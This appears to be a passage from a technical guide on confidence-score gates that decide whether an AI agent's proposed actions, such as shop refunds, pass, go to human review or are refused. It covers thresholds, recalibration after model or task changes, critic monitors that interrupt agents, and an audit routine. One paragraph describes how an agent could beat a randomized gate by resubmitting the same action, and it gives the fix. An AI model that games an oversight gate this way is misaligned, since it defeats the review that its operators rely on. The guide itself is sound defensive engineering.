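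A gate can also refuse some actions outright. If refusing a correct action costs *R*, such as through a lost customer, the average cost is *pR* for refusing, *C* for reviewing, and (1 − *p*)*L* for acting. The cheapest choice is to refuse when *p* is below *C*/*R*, act when it is above 1 − *C*/*L*, and review in between. For a $60 refund with *C* = $3 and *R* = $20, the shop refuses below 0.15 and pays above 0.95.

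The middle band narrows as reviews get more expensive. Here it disappears at $15 per review, and the shop should then pay above 0.75 and refuse below it. Clamps can keep scores from falling outside the band at either end. A floor of 0.50 leaves no score under 0.15, so cases the shop should refuse go to reviewers instead.

### Breaking ties at random

When many cases share a score, a gate can pass a random part of them, as Rabanser and Papernot suggest for reaching a chosen coverage. Under the cost-loss model, this never costs less than the cheaper of passing all of them and passing none. Each of the 500 capped actions costs 2.6 on average if it passes and 1 if a person reviews it. Passing 200 at random brings the total to 1,320, between the 1,000 for passing none and the 1,800 for passing all.

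Randomizing is more useful when the owner has a fixed review limit. If reviewers can handle only 800 actions, the gate has to pass 200, and choosing them at random keeps the expected errors at 5.2 instead of 13. Randomizing can also recover coverage lost to ties under conformal risk control.

A lottery treats identical cases differently. One customer gets a refund at once and another waits for a review, and the shop can't give a reason. A lottery also lets an agent improve its odds by resubmitting. If each attempt has a 40% chance of passing, an agent that submits the same action three times gets it through 78% of the time. Computing the random number from the order number prevents this, because every attempt then gets the same result, which an auditor can reproduce. The original score or a second signal is still a better tie-breaker when available.

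### Better forecasts and better decisions

An owner who replaces one score with another usually checks the new score's overall accuracy first. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig tested whether overall accuracy predicts good decisions. They took a year of European forecasts from a conventional weather model and a machine-learning model, each run as a 50-member ensemble, and simulated farmers who protect crops against frost whenever protection has the lower expected cost. They varied the temperature at which the crop dies and the relative cost of a missed frost.

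At 15 days ahead, the two models had similar overall accuracy scores, but costs with the machine-learning model were up to 15% lower for crops that survive moderate frost and up to 11% higher for more sensitive ones. These are the extremes across many simulated farmers, the cost functions are invented, and each model was compared with its own reference data. Even so, the study is strong evidence for testing a score at the costs its user faces. Two confidence scores with the same AUROC can likewise perform differently at a threshold of 0.99.

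Raeth and Ludwig also measure the gap between a forecast's implied cost and the actual cost. A gate's owner can do the same by adding the cost of reviews to the expected cost of errors among passed actions. With the original scores, the expected and actual costs are both 900. With halved log-odds and a threshold of 0.909, the actual cost is still 900, but the scores imply about 13 errors and a cost of 2,124. The decisions are unaffected, but anyone who budgets from those scores will set aside more than twice what is needed.

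A small gap between expected and actual costs isn't enough reason to choose a score. If every action scored 0.827, the gate would send all of them to review, and the expected and actual costs would both be 1,000. The owner should therefore choose the score with the lowest actual cost and use the gap to decide whether that score needs recalibration.

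## Keeping a gate valid when models, tasks or agents change

A gate's owner sets its threshold for one model, one prompt, one calibration curve and one mix of tasks. If any of these changes, the same threshold can pass different actions, or pass similar actions with a different error rate. The gate's code keeps running after such a change, so the owner has to look for it.

### When the base rate falls

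In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, a gate at 0.95 on the original scores passes 487 of the 827 right actions (58.9%) and 13 of the 173 wrong ones (7.5%). Suppose the shop starts selling a new line of products, and now only 600 of 1,000 proposals are right. Right and wrong actions still get each score in the same proportions as before. The gate then passes

- 600 × 0.589 = 353 right actions
- 400 × 0.075 = 30 wrong actions

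The error rate among passed actions is now 30 ÷ 383, or 7.8%, three times the earlier 2.6%. AUROC is unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

The scores are now too high by an amount the shop can calculate. The odds of being right have fallen from 827:173 to 600:400, so the odds behind every score must be multiplied by 0.314. A score of 0.995 (199 to 1) becomes 0.984 (62 to 1), and 0.96 becomes 0.88. This subtracts 1.16 from every log-odds, so refitting the intercept of a Platt curve is enough. A gate at 0.99 then passes nothing. That is the right result if an error costs 100 times as much as a review, because passing an action from even the safest group now has an expected cost of 1.6 reviews, while reviewing it costs 1.

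A threshold can stay valid when the base rate falls. If the model gives the harder cases lower scores, 96% of the actions scored 0.96 may still be right, and only coverage falls. The owner therefore has to check accuracy near the threshold as well as overall. Ranking can get worse at the same time, as it did when Alves and Vermeersch tested their probe on unfamiliar datasets.

### New model versions and prompts

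A new model can change the scores even if the tasks stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. These were ratings of quality, but a gate that uses an LLM judge depends on the same kind of score. The updates caused different problems:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Recalibration can largely correct a shift in the average.
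- Gemma 4 ranked the proposals differently from Gemma 3, so no curve fitted to the old scores could reproduce the new ones.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Recalibration can't separate them, so Zhang and Yang advise against deploying a judge that does this.

Although Mistral's scores had become less spread out, its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. Someone who read a few of its reviews would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, but had no effect on the older version. A prompt edit therefore needs the same checks as a new model.

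Some of the change between versions is ordinary randomness. After the Mistral update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but that was only 14 percentage points more than when the same version was run twice. An engineer should run the old version twice to measure this randomness before attributing changes to the new version.

Newer model versions aren't predictably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays. Severity shifted in all five, and agreement clearly changed in four, rising in two and falling in two.

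Switching models makes the old threshold even less reliable. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) compared six models as gates for an assistant that offers hints during a conversation. Limiting false alarms to 2% required a threshold of 0.205 for one model and 0.725 for another. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1, a measure that combines missed hints and false alarms, by 28 points.

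### Releasing the calibrator and threshold together

Refitting a calibration curve changes which original scores reach the threshold, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the shop refits a temperature every month on 200 labelled cases, and its gate requires a recalibrated score of 0.99. The model and the tasks haven't changed, and the original scores are calibrated, so the ideal temperature is 1. The table shows two samples that could occur by chance.

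| Original score | Cases in sample | Right in sample A | Right in sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 46 | 52 |
| 0.96 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| 0.995 | 40 | 39 | 40 |

Sample A gives a temperature of 1.18, which lowers the highest score from 0.995 to 0.989, so the gate sends all 1,000 actions to review. Sample B gives a temperature of 0.67, which raises a score of 0.96 to 0.991. The gate then passes 500 actions with 13 expected errors, instead of 200 with one. By chance alone, about one refit in seven would send every action to review, and about one in 70 would pass as many as sample B does.

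*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fitted temperature can matter at a fixed threshold. The researchers trained a small critic model to watch an agent and interrupt it when the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, and they fitted a separate temperature for each agent.

| Agent | Fitted temperature | Original score needed to exceed 0.6 | Interruptions per task, before and after |
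|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 8.81 | 0.97 | 2.50 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.27 | 0.72 | 2.36 → 1.74 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 2.78 → 2.71 |

The threshold was 0.6 throughout, but for GLM-4.7 it came to mean 0.97 on the original scale and cut interruptions by 71%.

The remedy is to release the calibrator, threshold, model version, prompt and comparison sign as one versioned package. If one team updates the calibrator on Monday and another updates the threshold on Tuesday, the gate runs for a day on a combination that nobody tested. A rollback should also restore the whole package.

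Before each release, the engineer should run last month's original scores through the old and new packages and compare coverage and known errors. If the owner chose the threshold as a probability, a refit may change coverage for a good reason, but the owner should approve the change first. A refit doesn't affect a gate that still uses the original score.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before it proposes a refund. If it takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If every error comes from misreading the returns policy at the start, the steps are all right or all wrong together, and the chance is 95%. If no two errors ever occur in the same task, the chance is 50%, even though the ten scores are the same in all three cases.

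The correct product uses each step's chance of being right *given that all earlier steps were right*, which a per-step score rarely measures. Even this product can underestimate the chance that the task succeeds, because an agent may notice a mistake and fix it.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested per-step confidence on questions that take long web searches to answer. They ran five open models eight times on each question and had them state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence referred to a plan they later dropped. A gate on the final refund can use the last score, which isn't yet available when a gate has to approve an irreversible step in the middle of the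 task.

Even the 0.85 may partly reflect how hard the questions were. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task. Early in a run, the monitors tested in the paper scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, while stopping runs early was worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

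A score that mainly reflects task difficulty can still help decide which tasks to review, but it becomes much less useful if the tasks narrow to one kind. An auditor can check for this weakness by running each task several times and calculating AUROC separately for each task.

### Calibrating a whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate the probability of success from the whole run instead of one step. They compute 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and its level at the start and end. A logistic regression combines them into one probability. They tested the method on eight sets of tasks. The table compares a sparser version, which drops most features, with simpler scores on three of those sets: two of factual and scientific questions and a very hard exam.

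| Tasks | Measure | Stated confidence | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | Whole-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ECE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The very large improvement in ECE on the exam is weak evidence that the features help. Judging by the Brier scores, the agent solved only about one question in ten, so the simpler scores were far too high, and a Platt curve's intercept could have removed much of the error. AUROC improved slightly on the exam and more on the other two sets.

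The exam results also show the effect of changing the task. When they fitted the regression on a different set of questions, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to the exam, AUROC was 0.645, the same as before to two decimal places, while ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. The scores ranked runs about as well as before, but any threshold based on their values would have been badly wrong.

They also fitted a general version on seven sets of tasks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA. It had a better ECE than a regression fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). A gate's owner who has labelled runs should probably choose whichever ranks runs better and recalibrate it.

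Giving an agent a new tool can also change its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with tools, and after training to use them. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
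| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the difference in subject may explain part of the contrast.

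They then trained agents with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. On Natural Questions, their preferred reward cut the small model's ECE from 0.528 to 0.303, raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, and slightly improved accuracy. A simpler reward based on the Brier score gave an ECE of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.941, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Choosing an agent by ECE and AUROC alone would therefore have favored the less accurate one. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

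### What happens after an interruption

The critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. On a set of factual questions, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, and warnings cut it to about 35%. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most four percentage points with the same critic.

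The AUROC may overstate the critic's predictive ability, because the test cases came from only 21 tasks and the critic may mostly have recognized the hard ones. But better predictions would not have solved the main problem, which was that interruptions lowered the success rate. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. The agents that lost a success had usually found the right answer at once, then abandoned it when interrupted. MiniMax often ran out of steps, and the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

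Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without interruptions, *r* the share of failures that interruptions turn into successes, and *d* the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

so interruptions help only if *p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). Across two sets of tasks, GLM-4.7 had *r* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.15, so it would have to fail more than 37.5% of the time. For MiniMax, the figure was about 74%. On simulated household tasks, where Qwen failed about 94% of the time, warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points.

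At the shop, a gate at 0.95 blocks 500 of the 1,000 actions, 160 of them wrong and 340 right. If the system returns blocked actions to an agent with GLM's rates, the agent fixes 40 and spoils 51, so the shop ends up with 11 more wrong actions than it would without the gate. A reviewer who fixes 90% of the wrong actions and spoils 2% of the right ones fixes 144 and spoils about 7. Both cases use the same score and threshold, so you have to compare final outcomes to tell which gate is worth using.

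Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without interruptions. If an agent succeeds on only one task in ten, 50 tasks contain about five successes, too few to estimate *d* well. The owner should then run more tasks, or let the agent finish several attempts without interruption and choose among them.

### A monitoring routine

The gate's log should keep the original scores. The owner can then combine daily counts, which need no labels, with a regular audit of outcomes.

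| Check | How often | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, by type of action | Daily | A change larger than normal daily variation | Look for a new model, prompt, calibrator or mix of tasks |
| Share of scores tied at the highest value | Daily | A sudden rise, or a share larger than the coverage the gate needs | Restore the previous version |
| Fixed set of about 200 past cases | Before every release, and weekly for a rented model | More cases cross the threshold than in two runs of the old version | Compare the ranking and ties before recalibrating |
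| Random sample of passed actions | Weekly or monthly | More errors than the limit set in advance | Send more actions to review, then refit |
| Random sample of blocked actions | Monthly | More right actions than expected | Check calibration and coverage |

The fixed cases should resemble current work. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 12.5% of their 48 test proposals crossed the decision boundary, but 33% of a larger, more typical set did. They recommend withholding a new judge if more than half of its scores have the same value. Many models give the same confidence score more than half the time, so a gate's owner should also compare how often the new and old versions repeat their most common score.

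The audit of passed actions needs an error limit that it will rarely exceed by chance. Suppose the normal error rate is 2.6% and the owner audits 200 passed actions at a time. A limit of ten errors gives a false alarm in fewer than 2% of audits. If the error rate rises to 7.8%, as in the example of the new products, each audit has about a 90% chance of detecting the rise. For a gate with a normal error rate of 0.5%, the owner needs much larger samples.

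The owner should refit after a trigger rather than on a fixed schedule, because refitting on a small monthly sample can shift a gate that was working, as in the temperature example. After a trigger, the owner should collect new labelled cases from both sides of the threshold. Until the new package is ready, a stricter threshold on the original score limits the damage if the score still ranks cases well. If it doesn't, every action where an error would be serious should go to review.
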